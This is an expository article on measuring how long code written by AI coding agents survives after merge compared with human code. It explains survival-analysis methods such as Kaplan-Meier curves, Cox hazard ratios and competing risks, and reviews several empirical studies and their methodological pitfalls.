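About two in three modifications recorded by line number never happened. The most precise tracker instead misses some real changes, mainly because `git blame` can match a line to an identical one elsewhere in the file. Such duplicates are common in code, since a line may contain only a closing bracket. The test covered only files with short later histories, so the figures may be worse for files that change often.

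As with SZZ, errors that affect one group more than another can distort a comparison, and this has happened in studies of agents. If a project often reorganises its older, human-written files, tracking code by line number will make human code look shorter-lived than it is.

Researchers also have to decide which lines to follow. Many repositories contain program-generated files and copies of outside libraries. Rebuilding such a file can end the lifetimes of thousands of lines at once, even though no one has reconsidered the code, so Rahman and colleagues leave these files out of their main analysis.

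### The Kaplan-Meier curve

Once each line has a birth date and either an event date or a censoring date, the researcher can estimate what share of lines survive to a given age. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method in 1958. It multiplies together the shares of lines that get past each day on which something changed:

```
S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × ...
```

S(t) is the estimated share of lines still unmodified at age t. The product has one factor for each age up to t at which lines changed. In each factor, d is the number of lines that changed at that age, and n is the number at risk, meaning lines that were still unmodified and under observation just before that age.

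Suppose a researcher follows ten lines of code until 30 June. The project merged nine of them on 1 May and the tenth on 31 May, so the tenth is only 30 days old when the study ends.

| Age in days | What happens | Lines at risk | Factor | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One line changes | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 10 | Two lines change | 9 | 7/9 | 0.70 |
| 30 | The newest line is censored | 7 | none | 0.70 |
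| 40 | One line changes | 6 | 5/6 | 0.583 |
| 60 | Five untouched lines are censored | 5 | none | 0.583 |

Counting the unmodified lines gives six out of ten, or 0.60. That treats the newest line as if it had lasted 60 days, although the researcher watched it for only 30. Leaving that line out gives five out of nine, or 0.556, but discards the 30 days it survived. The Kaplan-Meier method counts the line among those at risk on days 3 and 10 and drops it after day 30.

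The gap between 0.60 and 0.583 is small because only one line is new. It grows with the share of new lines, which matters when agent code is newer than human code. Suppose both kinds of code last equally long, with survival of 0.70 at 30 days and 0.583 at 60 days. If all the human lines are 60 days old, 58.3% of them are unmodified. If half the agent lines are 30 days old and the rest are 60, 64.2% are unmodified, and if nine-tenths are 30 days old, 68.8% are. A simple count would therefore favour the agent by up to 10.5 percentage points, while the Kaplan-Meier estimate at 60 days would be about 0.583 for both. If every agent line were 30 days old, the agent's curve would stop there, and the researcher could compare the groups only up to that age.

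The correction depends on assumptions that D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021) describe in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, a tutorial for medical researchers. One is that censoring is unrelated to the outcome. A fixed end date mostly satisfies this, but a repository that disappears because its owners abandoned the code does not. Another is that subjects who enter early and late have the same chance of survival. In the example, this means that after day 30 the newest line would have fared like the nine older ones, which could be wrong if the project became much busier in the summer.

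Ten lines are also far too few for a precise estimate. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.90 for survival at 60 days. Even this interval is too narrow if the same commit changed both lines on day 10, because the formula treats the two changes as independent.

### Cox regression and the hazard ratio

A Kaplan-Meier curve describes one group at a time and can't adjust for other differences between groups. To compare agent and human code, researchers usually use Cox regression. It models the hazard, which is the rate at which lines that have survived to a given age change at that age:

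```
hazard at age t = baseline(t) × HR^agent
```

Here `agent` is 1 for an agent-written line and 0 for a human-written one. Human-written lines therefore have the baseline hazard, and agent-written lines have that baseline multiplied by the hazard ratio, HR. The baseline can vary over time in any way. Researchers can add further multipliers, such as one for pull request size.

The method estimates HR from which line changes each time a change occurs, without estimating the baseline. Suppose 60 agent lines and 40 human lines are still unmodified at the same age. If HR is 1, the next line to change has a 60% chance of being the agent's. If HR is 0.5, the 60 agent lines are together as likely to change next as 30 human lines, so the chance is 30/70, or 43%. The software finds the HR that best fits all the changes.

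If 10 of every 1,000 unmodified human lines change on a given day, an HR of 0.8 means that 8 of every 1,000 unmodified agent lines change that day. The HR is a ratio of daily rates. Dumas and Stensrud (2025) warn in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* that people often mistake it for a ratio of total risks. Suppose 58.3% of human lines survive 60 days and the HR is 0.5. Agent survival is then 0.583 to the power 0.5, or 76.4%. By day 60, 41.7% of human lines and 23.6% of agent lines have changed, so the ratio of total risks is 0.57. This ratio moves closer to 1 as more lines change.

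Projects differ greatly in how often they rewrite code, and agents may work mostly in the busy ones. In this invented example, agent and human lines fare identically within each project:

| | Agent lines changed | Human lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Busy project | 450 of 900 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Quiet project | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Both together | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

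Pooling the projects makes agent code look more than three times as likely to change as human code. Stratifying by repository avoids this by giving each repository its own baseline, so the model compares a line only with lines from the same project. However, a repository with only one kind of code then adds nothing to the comparison. Of the 215 repositories that Rahman and colleagues followed, only 31 contained both Devin's code and human code.

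Even with stratification, the lines aren't independent, because one commit can change hundreds of them. Clustering the standard errors by repository accounts for this and can make them much larger. In one of Rahman and colleagues' models, the standard error of the logarithm of HR was 0.008 when they treated lines as independent and 0.38 when they clustered. For an HR of exactly 1, that would widen the 95% confidence interval from 0.98–1.02 to 0.47–2.11.

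A few huge pull requests can also dominate the estimate. Rahman and colleagues imagine a project in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone soon reformats, while 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. The first figure describes the project's code as a whole and the second describes a typical contribution, so a study should report which it used.

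### When the hazard ratio changes over time

A single hazard ratio makes sense only if it stays roughly constant as the code ages. Statisticians call this the proportional hazards assumption. If agent lines change at twice the human rate in the first month and half the human rate afterward, a Cox model may give an average near 1, which describes neither period. The average also depends on when the study stops.

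The ratio can drift even if nothing about the code changes. Suppose that agents and people each write 500 fragile lines and 500 solid ones. Solid lines never change. Each month, 20% of the remaining fragile human lines change, and 40% of the remaining fragile agent lines do. A researcher who can't tell fragile lines from solid ones sees this:

| Month | Human lines that change | Agent lines that change | Ratio of the rates |
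|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 64 of 820 | 72 of 680 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 41 of 705 | 26 of 565 | 0.79 |

By month 5 the agent's code looks more durable than the human code, although its fragile lines still change at twice the human rate. Most of those fragile lines are already gone, so a smaller share of the surviving lines is fragile in the agent's code than in the human code.

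Statisticians disagree about how much this matters in practice. Dumas and Stensrud consider it a reason to prefer comparing survival curves. In *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) simulated medical trials and found large distortions only when the hidden trait raised the hazard at least fifteenfold. They also point out that a changing ratio can be real and informative. In one study of dialysis patients, during the first weeks, those who received a kidney transplant died at 2.8 times the rate of those still waiting, but after a year they died at 0.3 times the rate.

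The invented example is extreme because its solid lines have no hazard at all, but code may be closer to that extreme than patients are. A line that holds a version number changes at every release, while a line in a finished function may stay the same for a decade. Reading a falling HR as proof that agent code improves with age is therefore risky.

One remedy is to estimate a separate HR for each period, such as the first 30 days, days 30 to 90 and everything after. This reveals a change in the ratio but does not remove the selection effect. Another is to use restricted mean survival time, the average number of days that a line stays unmodified within a fixed period. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend it for clinical trials because it doesn't require proportional hazards. It equals the area under the survival curve. For the ten lines, over 60 days, it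 is:

```
3 × 1.00 + 7 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.70 + 20 × 0.583 ≈ 42 days
```

The curve stays at 1.00 for three days, at 0.90 for the next seven, and so on. If another group's average were 45 days, its lines would have lasted three days longer on average within that period. A difference in days is easier to interpret than a ratio.

The result depends on the period, so researchers should choose it before they see the data, and it can't be longer than the time they observed the code. Rahman and colleagues use 90 and 150 days because they followed every line for at least five months. An early disadvantage and a later advantage can also cancel out, so the difference between two groups can be zero even when their curves are very different. A plot of the curves would show both the disadvantage and the advantage.

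### When a line can end for different reasons

The survival analysis described so far treats every modification alike, but a bug fix is more relevant to reliability than a new feature. Bug fixes are difficult to analyze separately because each line has only one first modification. If a developer deletes a line to make room for a feature, a bug fix can no longer end that line's life. Statisticians call such mutually exclusive outcomes competing risks.

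Suppose that bug fixes ended the lines that changed on days 3 and 40, and that a new feature ended the two that changed on day 10. To estimate the share of lines that a bug fix ends within 60 days, the researcher multiplies the share still unmodified just before each fix by the rate of fixes among them:

```
day 3:   1.00 × 1/10 = 0.100
day 40:  0.70 × 1/6  = 0.117
total                  0.217
```

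This total is the cumulative incidence of bug fixes. The feature accounts for another 0.200, and the two add up to the 0.417 of lines that did not survive. Treating the two lines that the feature ended as censored and subtracting the Kaplan-Meier estimate from 1 gives 0.25, which is too high because it assumes that those lines could still have needed a fix later. Jay, Eskander and colleagues (2026) warn medical researchers against the same mistake in *Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses*.

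Researchers can then compare agent and human code with two kinds of hazard ratio. A cause-specific ratio compares the rates of bug fixes among lines that nobody has yet modified. On day 40 of the example, the rate is one in six. A Fine-Gray ratio, named after the statisticians who introduced it in 1999, also keeps lines modified for other reasons in the denominator of each rate. In the example, these are the two lines modified for the feature. They have slightly reduced weight to allow for censoring, so the rate on day 40 is one in nearly eight.

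The subdistribution rate still counts lines as at risk when they can no longer have a bug fix as their first modification. This makes it correspond directly to the cumulative incidence, the share of all merged lines whose first modification was a bug fix. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, acknowledge that counting these lines has puzzled many people. The subdistribution rate and the cause-specific hazard are equal at the merge and diverge as other kinds of change accumulate.

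The two ratios can therefore lead to different conclusions. Suppose that each month bug fixes modify 10% of the remaining unmodified lines in both groups, while new features modify 10% of those lines in the agent group and 40% in the human group. If each group starts with 1,000 lines, bug fixes modify 100 lines in each during the first month. In the second month, they modify 80 of the 800 remaining agent lines and 50 of the 500 remaining human lines. The cause-specific ratio is 1, because bug fixes modify the remaining lines at the same rate in both groups. But after two months, bug fixes have modified 18% of the original agent lines and 15% of the human ones, so the Fine-Gray ratio is above 1.

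The cause-specific ratio is the better guide to how sound the code is, because a group's Fine-Gray result also depends on how often people rewrite its code for other reasons. Ana would want the cumulative incidence to plan repairs. Jay and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of ratio where possible, and using a Fine-Gray ratio mainly to see which group has the higher incidence, not how much higher it is. Xia and Miller report both ratios for agent and human code.

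Both ratios depend on correctly classifying the reason for each change, and they miss some faults even when every classification is correct. If Ben had deleted the agent's date function for a redesign before any user noticed the wrong dates, its faulty line would have counted as removed for a feature.

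## Does agent-written code last as long as human code?

Researchers who have followed agents' code after it was merged disagree about how long it lasts. Popescu and colleagues found that, over three weeks, human code lasted longer than code from any of the agents they studied. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, report that among functions and classes that were later removed, those written by agents lasted a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those written by humans. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, the answer depends on the agent. Rahman and colleagues found that agents' lines of code did not change sooner than human lines in the same projects. All four studies cover code that agents wrote up to the summer of 2025, so newer agents can't explain the disagreement.

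### Commits, functions and files

Popescu and colleagues sampled 1,560 commits from each of five agents (Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules) and the same number from people. Each was the first commit with real changes in a pull request that a project later merged. They checked whether every line each commit added was still unchanged three days, one week and three weeks later. Nearly half the human commits were intact after three days, and the human share was higher than every agent's at all three points.

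The differences were statistically significant but small. Popescu and colleagues measured them with Cliff's delta, which ranged from −0.05 to −0.14. Delta is the chance that a randomly chosen agent commit has higher survival than a randomly chosen human commit, minus the chance of the reverse. At −0.14, the human commit has higher survival 14 percentage points more often than the agent's.

Requiring every line to survive puts large commits at a disadvantage. The median human pull request in the data has 60 lines, and the median Claude Code pull request has 376. If each line independently had a 1% chance of changing within three weeks, commits of those sizes would stay intact 55% and 2% of the time, respectively. The real effect is weaker because lines often change together, and size can't explain the result for Codex, whose pull requests were slightly smaller than human ones. Projects also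 differ in how quickly their code changes. Popescu and colleagues balanced their sample by repositories' star counts, but they don't report comparing agents and people within the same repository.

Pham and Ghaleb searched the diffs in AIDev for new functions and classes in TypeScript, Python and Go. They found 7,338 in agents' pull requests and 8,089 in human ones, and recorded how many days each one lasted before a commit removed it. In one case, a documentation change to a Microsoft software kit introduced a function that another pull request removed two days later.

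The medians of 3 and 34 days cover only the functions and classes that someone removed, which were 7.3% of the agents' and 4.1% of the human ones, so they are not the lifetimes of typical functions. Leaving out the rest makes newer code look short-lived, because if a function enters a project four weeks before the data ends, any removal in the data must have come within four weeks. Codex, which wrote most of the agents' pull requests, came out only in mid-May 2025, while the human pull requests go back to January.

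The study also appears to have looked for later changes only among the pull requests in AIDev, so it seems to have missed most of those changes. It found later changes to 3.4% of the files that human pull requests had created. Rahman and colleagues searched the projects' whole histories and found later changes to 88% of the files that human pull requests had touched. Existing files may change more often than new ones, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

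Pham and Ghaleb suggest that agents' code disappears sooner because agents do more work on documentation and tests, which change quickly. However, in Rahman and colleagues' data, lines in test files lasted longer than other lines. The higher removal rate for agents may be real, but the study is weak evidence for how long their code typically lasts.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* measured churn after each merged pull request by counting commits over the next 90 days to the file the request had changed most, then dividing by the number of lines the request changed. The human pull requests came from repositories that also had agents' work. Claude Code had the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for humans. Copilot and Cursor were also below the human level, while Codex and Devin were close to it.

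Claude Code's result mostly reflects the size of its pull requests. Its median request changed 495 lines and the median human one changed 52, so when churn is divided by size, the same number of later commits would give Claude Code about a tenth of the churn. Before dividing, the difference between the two was negligible. Copilot's lower churn is more convincing because it appears both before and after dividing by size.

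The paper also reports revert rates from a search of later commits: 6.1% for Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for humans. The human rate is about seven times the highest that other studies have found, probably because the search counts any commit to the file with a revert-like message, even if it undoes somebody else's change. Devin's rate may therefore be higher only because it worked in files where people revert more often.

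### Every line in 215 projects

Rahman and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They followed all 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests added to 215 repositories, leaving out copied and generated files. They stopped at the end of 2025, so every line had at least five months to change. They compared agents' lines only with human lines in the same repository and adjusted for the size of the pull request.

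When each pull request had equal weight, agents' lines changed at 0.83 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). By the end of 2025, people or agents had changed 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of human lines. When each line had equal weight, the hazard ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), so the difference could easily be chance. An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, reported a clearer advantage for agents (hazard ratio 0.842). Secondary accounts still repeat that figure, which the current version supersedes.

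The two weightings differ because a few huge pull requests dominate the result when each line counts equally, as in Rahman and colleagues' hypothetical project with one 10,000-line change among 100. The real data is less extreme, but the largest human pull request still added more than 34,000 lines, and the largest Devin one supplied 41.6% of all Devin's lines. The result per pull request is therefore the better guide to what will happen to the next pull request Ana merges.

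The agents also differed from one another. These are the hazard ratios when each pull request counts once:

| Agent | Pull requests | HR compared with human code | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 491 | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.84 |
| Copilot | 489 | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.94 |
| Devin | 412 | 0.96 | 0.82 to 1.11 |
| Claude Code | 31 | 1.66 | 0.81 to 3.41 |
| Cursor | 44 | 1.81 | 0.91 to 3.60 |

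Codex and Copilot account for the overall advantage of agent-written code. Code from Cursor and Claude Code didn't last as long as human code, but Rahman and colleagues don't interpret those two results, because one pull request supplied about a quarter of Cursor's lines and another supplied a third of Claude Code's.

The agents' advantage emerged over months. The hazard ratio for all agents was close to 1 in the first two weeks, consistent with the churn figures, but fell to 0.85 between then and day 90 and to 0.65 afterward. This may explain part of the disagreement with Popescu and colleagues, who stopped after three weeks. A hazard ratio can also fall because one group loses its fragile lines early, but that is less likely here because agent and human lines changed at about the same rate at the start.

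Over the first 150 days, agent-written lines stayed unmodified only 2.2 days longer on average than human-written lines, and the confidence interval (−3.4 to 7.9 days) includes zero.

Merge dates could also explain some of the difference. The median merge date was 18 June 2025 for supervised assistants' pull requests and 9 April for human ones, so day 100 falls in late September for a typical assistant's line and in mid-July for a typical human one. If the projects were less active in autumn, the assistants' code would seem to last longer. Among pull requests merged from 16 May onward, when OpenAI released Codex, the hazard ratio for agents was 0.70, and even Devin's code lasted longer than human code (0.61, from only 133 Devin pull requests). But when Rahman and colleagues compared code merged into the same repository in the same month, the ratio for supervised assistants was 0.96 (0.74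 to 1.24). This estimate is imprecise because only 128 of the 657 combinations of repository and month contained both kinds of code, but it comes from the closest match between the two groups and shows no clear advantage for the assistants.

The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that agents' code is disposable, and weaker evidence that it lasts longer than human code.

### The same code, analysed 88 ways

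In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues published a second study of the same pull requests to find out how much their own result, and those of other researchers, depended on method. They identified nine choices that a study of merged code has to make:

1. How to follow a line through later commits.
2. Whether to keep copied and generated files.
3. Whether to count lines, blocks of lines, files or pull requests, and how much weight to give each.
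4. Which edits count as modifications.
5. How to infer the reason for a modification.
6. Whether to compare code across all repositories or only within each one.
7. Whether to treat lines from the same repository as independent when calculating uncertainty.
8. How long to follow the code.
9. How to identify who modified it.

The reason for a change and the person who made it don't affect how long a line lasts, so the study examines those choices separately. It combines the options for tracking, files, units, edits and comparisons in every way the data allow, which gives 44 analyses of Devin's code and 44 of the supervised assistants' code, half of them across repositories and half within. The table shows how many analyses had a significant difference from human code when Rahman and colleagues clustered the errors by repository.

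| Agents | Comparison | Agents' code lasted longer | No significant difference | Agents' code changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistants | Across repositories | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised assistants | Within repositories | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin | Across repositories | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin | Within repositories | 0 | 22 | 0 |

The supervised assistants' hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of the 44 analyses. The only significant result above 1 came from an analysis that counted blocks of lines and tracked them by line number, the least accurate tracking method.

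Running so many analyses will produce some significant results by chance. To estimate how many, Rahman and colleagues shuffled the agent and human labels among the pull requests 500 times and repeated every analysis on the shuffled data. The shuffled data rarely produced counts as high as the assistants' 13 and 11 (p = 0.008 for each), but often produced counts as high as Devin's three "sooner" results (p = 0.35).

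Much of the assistants' advantage comes from Copilot. In the 53 repositories with both Copilot and human code, Copilot's lines changed at 0.65 times the human rate (0.46 to 0.95) when each line counted once. The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1, so the overall result for supervised assistants does not show that code from any one of these three lasts longer than human code.

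### Which choices changed the result?

The next table shows the hazard ratio after changes to the method of a baseline analysis. The baseline compares every line across all repositories using the most precise tracker. Bold figures are statistically significant with standard errors clustered by repository.

| Change to the method | Devin | Supervised assistants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.89 |
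| Keep copied and generated files | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Follow at most 20 files per pull request and 100 lines per file | 1.29 | **0.67** |
| Apply those limits and track by line number | 0.99 | **0.77** |
| Count each pull request once | 1.19 | **0.72** |
| Count each block of consecutive lines once | **1.56** | 0.83 |
| Ignore edits that change only names, values or formatting | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Compare within repositories | 1.06 | 0.81 |
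| Require eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | Too few pull requests |

Including or excluding copied and generated files changes the results most. Human pull requests contained 96% of the lines that Rahman and colleagues' first study identified as copied or generated, and most of those came from a single bundled file. The share of human lines that changed was 46.5% with these files and 25.0% without them. Devin's hazard ratio of 0.39 mainly reflects how often projects rebuild these files, so it doesn't prove that Devin writes exceptionally durable code.

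A single pull request explains much of the variation in Devin's results. It added 36,537 lines to the project pdfme, which is 41.7% of Devin's lines, and only 4.8% of them had changed by the end of 2025. Outside Devin's five largest pull requests, 37.5% of its lines had changed. Removing the pdfme request alone raises Devin's ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. Counting each pull request or block once, or following only a sample of lines, reduces that request's influence and also moves the ratio above 1. The assistants' lines come from many more pull requests, so their ratio stays below 1 in every row.

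The pdfme pull request also explains why Devin looked worse over a longer observation period. Requiring eight months of follow-up excludes every pull request merged after April 2025, including that one, and these contain 61.7% of Devin's lines. When Rahman and colleagues followed the remaining pull requests for only five months, the ratio was 1.72, almost the same as with eight, so the ratio rose because of the excluded code rather than the extra months.

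The definition of a modification mattered less. It had the largest effect on Devin, whose code people often restyle. In lingo.dev, one commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic check. That commit counts as 128 modifications under Rahman and colleagues' usual definition and 17 under the stricter one in the table. Minor edits of this kind made up 14.2% of the modifications to Devin's code and 5.8% of those to human code. The stricter definition never changed which code lasted longer, but it did make the assistants' advantage within repositories statistically significant (HR 0.72, interval 0.48 to 0.92).

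Comparing across repositories is especially risky for Devin because it worked in different kinds of projects. The median repository with Devin's code had nine contributors, compared with four for the others. Only 10 of the 215 repositories had code from both Devin and a supervised assistant. When Rahman and colleagues limited the starting analysis to the 31 repositories with Devin's code, all of which also had human code, Devin's ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.62.

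How uncertainty is calculated had the greatest effect on the verdict for Devin. If lines are treated as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses across repositories show Devin's code changing significantly sooner than human code. Clustering by pull request reduces this to nine, and by repository to three. The hazard ratios stay the same, but the confidence intervals widen. In the starting analysis, Devin's interval is 0.88 to 0.91 with independent lines and 0.43 to 1.89 with clustering by repository. The wider interval is much more believable for code from only 31 repositories.

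Accounting for clustering also weakens the evidence that supervised assistants' code lasts longer, but much of that evidence remains. Across repositories, their code lasted significantly longer in 21 of the 22 analyses when lines were treated as independent, and in 13 when allowing for clustering.

### How large a difference could the study detect?

The study found no significant difference within repositories between how long Devin's code and human code last, but it included too few repositories to show that they last equally long. With 31 repositories, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio only if the ratio was below 0.32 or above 3.13. If Devin's lines changed at twice the human rate, the study would probably have missed the difference. For the supervised assistants, which shared 128 repositories with human authors, the limits were 0.63 and 1.58.

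The estimates are so imprecise because results vary widely between projects. In the weave repository, 17.2% of 332 lines from supervised assistants changed, compared with 93.2% of 296 human lines. In mini-qr, 73.3% of 30 assistant lines changed, compared with 1.3% of 1,068 human lines. A team that looked only at its own repository could confidently conclude either that assistant code lasts longer or that human code does.

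Choosing the time period after seeing the data also makes it easy to find a pattern. Rahman and colleagues noticed from the survival curves that Devin's code seemed to change quickly in the first week, and within repositories the hazard ratio for that week was 1.72 (p = 0.007). They then split the 31 repositories at random into two halves, chose the early period using one half and tested it on the other. The effect did not reappear in any of five such splits. They treat it only as a hypothesis for later studies, which is probably right.

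The data could not simply be extended to newer agents. In the first half of 2026, Devin opened pull requests in only six of the 215 repositories. Jules, which AIDev does not cover, had about 76,000 merged pull requests on GitHub in the same period. The hazard ratios therefore describe code from mid-2025 agents, although the measurement problems apply to any agent.

### Repeating the earlier studies

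Rahman and colleagues also applied the designs of five published studies to their own data, as closely as they could. Pham and Ghaleb's study was not among them.

They adapted Popescu and colleagues' design to follow individual lines, because their data did not identify the first commit of each pull request. After three weeks, these shares of lines were still unmodified:

| Author | Unmodified after three weeks |
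|---|---|
| Copilot | 96.1% |
| Codex | 93.2% |
| Humans | 91.7% |
| Devin | 88.6% |
| Claude Code | 81.8% |
| Cursor | 77.2% |

This agrees with Popescu and colleagues about Devin and Claude Code but not about Copilot and Codex. The disagreement may be partly because following lines instead of whole commits removes the penalty for large commits. When Rahman and colleagues compared code within repositories, only Copilot's code differed significantly from human code, and its lines lasted longer (hazard ratio 0.65).

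Under the design of *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Copilot again had lower churn than humans, but Claude Code had slightly higher churn than humans instead of much lower. Once the analysis accounted for the repository, no agent differed significantly from humans.

Xia and Miller, who had already compared code within repositories, found an overall hazard ratio of 1.11. Applying their design to the new data gave 0.92. Neither ratio was significant, so neither study found a clear overall difference between agent and human code.

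The other two studies measured different things. Sawada and colleagues studied who maintains agents' files, and in both datasets people do most of the maintenance. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied whether a pull request needs a follow-up fix within 30 days. Rahman and colleagues could check only for modifications of any kind, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts that study. It does show that mixing projects affects the comparison. Within 30 days, 51.7% of Devin's pull requests and 46.0% of human ones had at least one modified line, but in the repositories that contained both, Devin's were less likely to be modified.

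These repeated analyses suggest that much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Neither Popescu and colleagues nor *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports clustering by repository, and the differences both found between agents and people mostly disappeared in comparisons within repositories. The most robust finding is that Copilot's code survives longer.

Rahman and colleagues recommend that future studies:

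- follow a line's identity instead of its line number, and check the result with a second tracker;
- leave out copied and generated files, follow all the remaining lines, and report results both per line and per pull request;
- report deletions, edits to content and changes of spacing separately;
- check automatic labels for the reasons behind changes against human labels;
- compare code within repositories, and state how many repositories contribute and how small a difference the study could detect;
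- cluster errors by repository;
- state how long they followed the code and which pull requests that requirement excluded;
- explain how they identified who made later changes;
- test whether the hazard ratio varies with the age of the code;
- publish the results of many reasonable combinations of choices instead of one.

Few companies that publish figures on AI code will do all of this. A reader with little time could ask whether the company compared agent and human code within the same projects, and how much of the code came from the few largest pull requests.

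### Unused code and code that people avoid

Even a perfect measurement of survival would not show why the code survived. Stable code may contain faults that nobody has found yet, and it may be in parts of a system that rarely change, as Rahman and colleagues point out.

In Rahman and colleagues' data, supervised assistants put 35.6% of their lines in test files, compared with 24.1% for humans, and lines in test files changed at 0.73 times the rate of other lines. When the researchers adjusted for test files and for each file's age and recent history, the hazard ratio for all agents moved from 0.83 to 0.88, so about a quarter of the agents' advantage came from the kinds of files they worked on.

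Code can also survive because nobody uses it. Suppose Ana asks the agent to make the invoice program export its records to an accounting package that none of the program's customer firms has. The 200 lines of export code could last for years, because no user will report a fault in them or ask for an improvement. Git doesn't record how often code runs, so these lines count the same as 200 lines that calculate the tax on every invoice.

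People may leave code alone because they are afraid of breaking it. Suppose an agent writes a 300-line function for discounts, full of nested conditions. A developer needs to add a discount for charities but can't tell what else an edit would affect, so he writes a second function that adjusts the result of the first. All 300 of the agent's lines survive, and anyone who later finds a wrong discount has two functions to check. If the agent had written a clearer function, the developer would have edited a few of its lines, and the agent's survival rate would have been lower.

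None of these studies measures how often this happens. A researcher could look for it by checking whether people working on a file edit the agent's functions as readily as human-written functions of similar age and purpose, or keep adding new code around them. Finding unused code would require records of the program running, which a repository usually doesn't contain.

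## Does agent-written code need more bug fixes?

Survival analysis shows when someone changed an agent's code, but why they changed it is better evidence about reliability. Ben shortened the payment term and Ana repaired the invoice dates. Each changed one of the agent's lines, but only Ana's change was corrective maintenance, meaning that it fixed a defect. Two groups of code can change equally often and still differ in reliability if more of the changes in one group are repairs.

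Researchers disagree about whether agent-written code needs more bug fixes. Two studies from 2026 found that agents' code needed fixes about one and a half times as often as human code, while others found fewer fixes or no clear difference. The results depend partly on how researchers decide which changes count as fixes.

### How researchers assign a reason

Most studies start from categories that Swanson proposed in 1976, which *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) lists as corrective, adaptive and perfective. Adaptive changes respond to new circumstances, and perfective changes improve code that already works. Many researchers add preventive changes, such as new tests. Studies draw the boundaries differently. For example, Rahman and colleagues counted new features as perfective in their first study and as adaptive in their second. The corrective category varies less, so it is the easiest to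 compare across studies.

The simplest way to assign a reason to a commit is to search its message for keywords, such as "fix" in Ana's message. Some projects make this easier by starting each message with a standard prefix, such as `fix:` or `feat:`. A message often matches several categories, so the rules need an order of priority.

Keyword rules often mislabel commits as bug fixes. *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019) reanalysed a well-known study of whether some programming languages lead to more bugs. Professional developers read a sample of the original study's commits and judged that 36% of those labelled as bug fixes were something else. One was mislabelled because its message mentioned "infix operators", which contains "fix". Rahman and colleagues note that the number of languages associated with defects fell from 11 to 4 after the reanalysis accounted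 for wrong labels and differences between projects.

The keyword "auth" falsely matched agents' "Co-authored-by" lines, which had an even larger effect. When Rahman and colleagues matched only whole words, preventive changes made up 3.9% of the commits that modified agents' code and 3.5% of those that modified human code. When they let keywords match parts of words, the shares rose to 29.7% and 18.8%.

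A language model can instead read the whole message, and the diff if necessary, and judge the main purpose of the change. To check either method, researchers compare its labels with a person's. They usually report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Suppose two people each label 30 of 100 commits as fixes, and give the same label to 90 of the 100. If they had assigned their labels at random, they would have agreed on about 58. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.76. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

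### More fixes to agents' lines

Xia and Miller published the most detailed evidence that agents' code needs more repairs. They started with 2,860 GitHub projects that had at least ten stars and pull requests from both agents and people, and kept the 182 in which agents had been active for months. They followed the lines that agents and people added between May 2025 and May 2026, which makes their data newer than AIDev's. They identified agents' commits by author names, email addresses and signatures.

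Their classifier scores every possible reason for a commit, based on the types of files the commit changes and on prefixes and keywords in the first line of its message. It picks the reason with the highest score. If no reason clearly scores highest, a language model chooses one using the full message and the file names. One of the researchers labelled 100 commits by hand, and these labels matched the classifier's almost perfectly (kappa 0.94).

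Lines written by agents were later changed at 1.11 times the rate of human-written lines in the same projects (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so there was no clear overall difference. However, bug fixes changed agents' lines at 1.49 times the human rate (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines, a difference of about 13 lines per thousand. Most of that difference arose in the first few weeks.

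The paper gives the excess as both 46% and 49%, and both figures are correct. The 46% comes from the Fine-Gray ratio and the 49% from the cause-specific hazard ratio, which is the better guide to how sound the code is. The figures are close because the other kinds of change, taken together, ended agent-written and human-written lines at fairly similar rates.

Neither figure is precise. The interval for the cause-specific ratio runs from an excess of 5% to one of 112%. Xia and Miller also compared five classes of maintenance, and the corrective result would not pass the stricter threshold that statisticians often use for five comparisons, though the large deficit they found in management changes, such as version updates, would.

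The measure also counts corrected lines rather than bug fixes, so a fix that rewrites a 100-line function counts as 100, whereas Ana's repair counts as one. The excess could therefore mean that agents' code needed more fixes, or that each fix replaced more of it.

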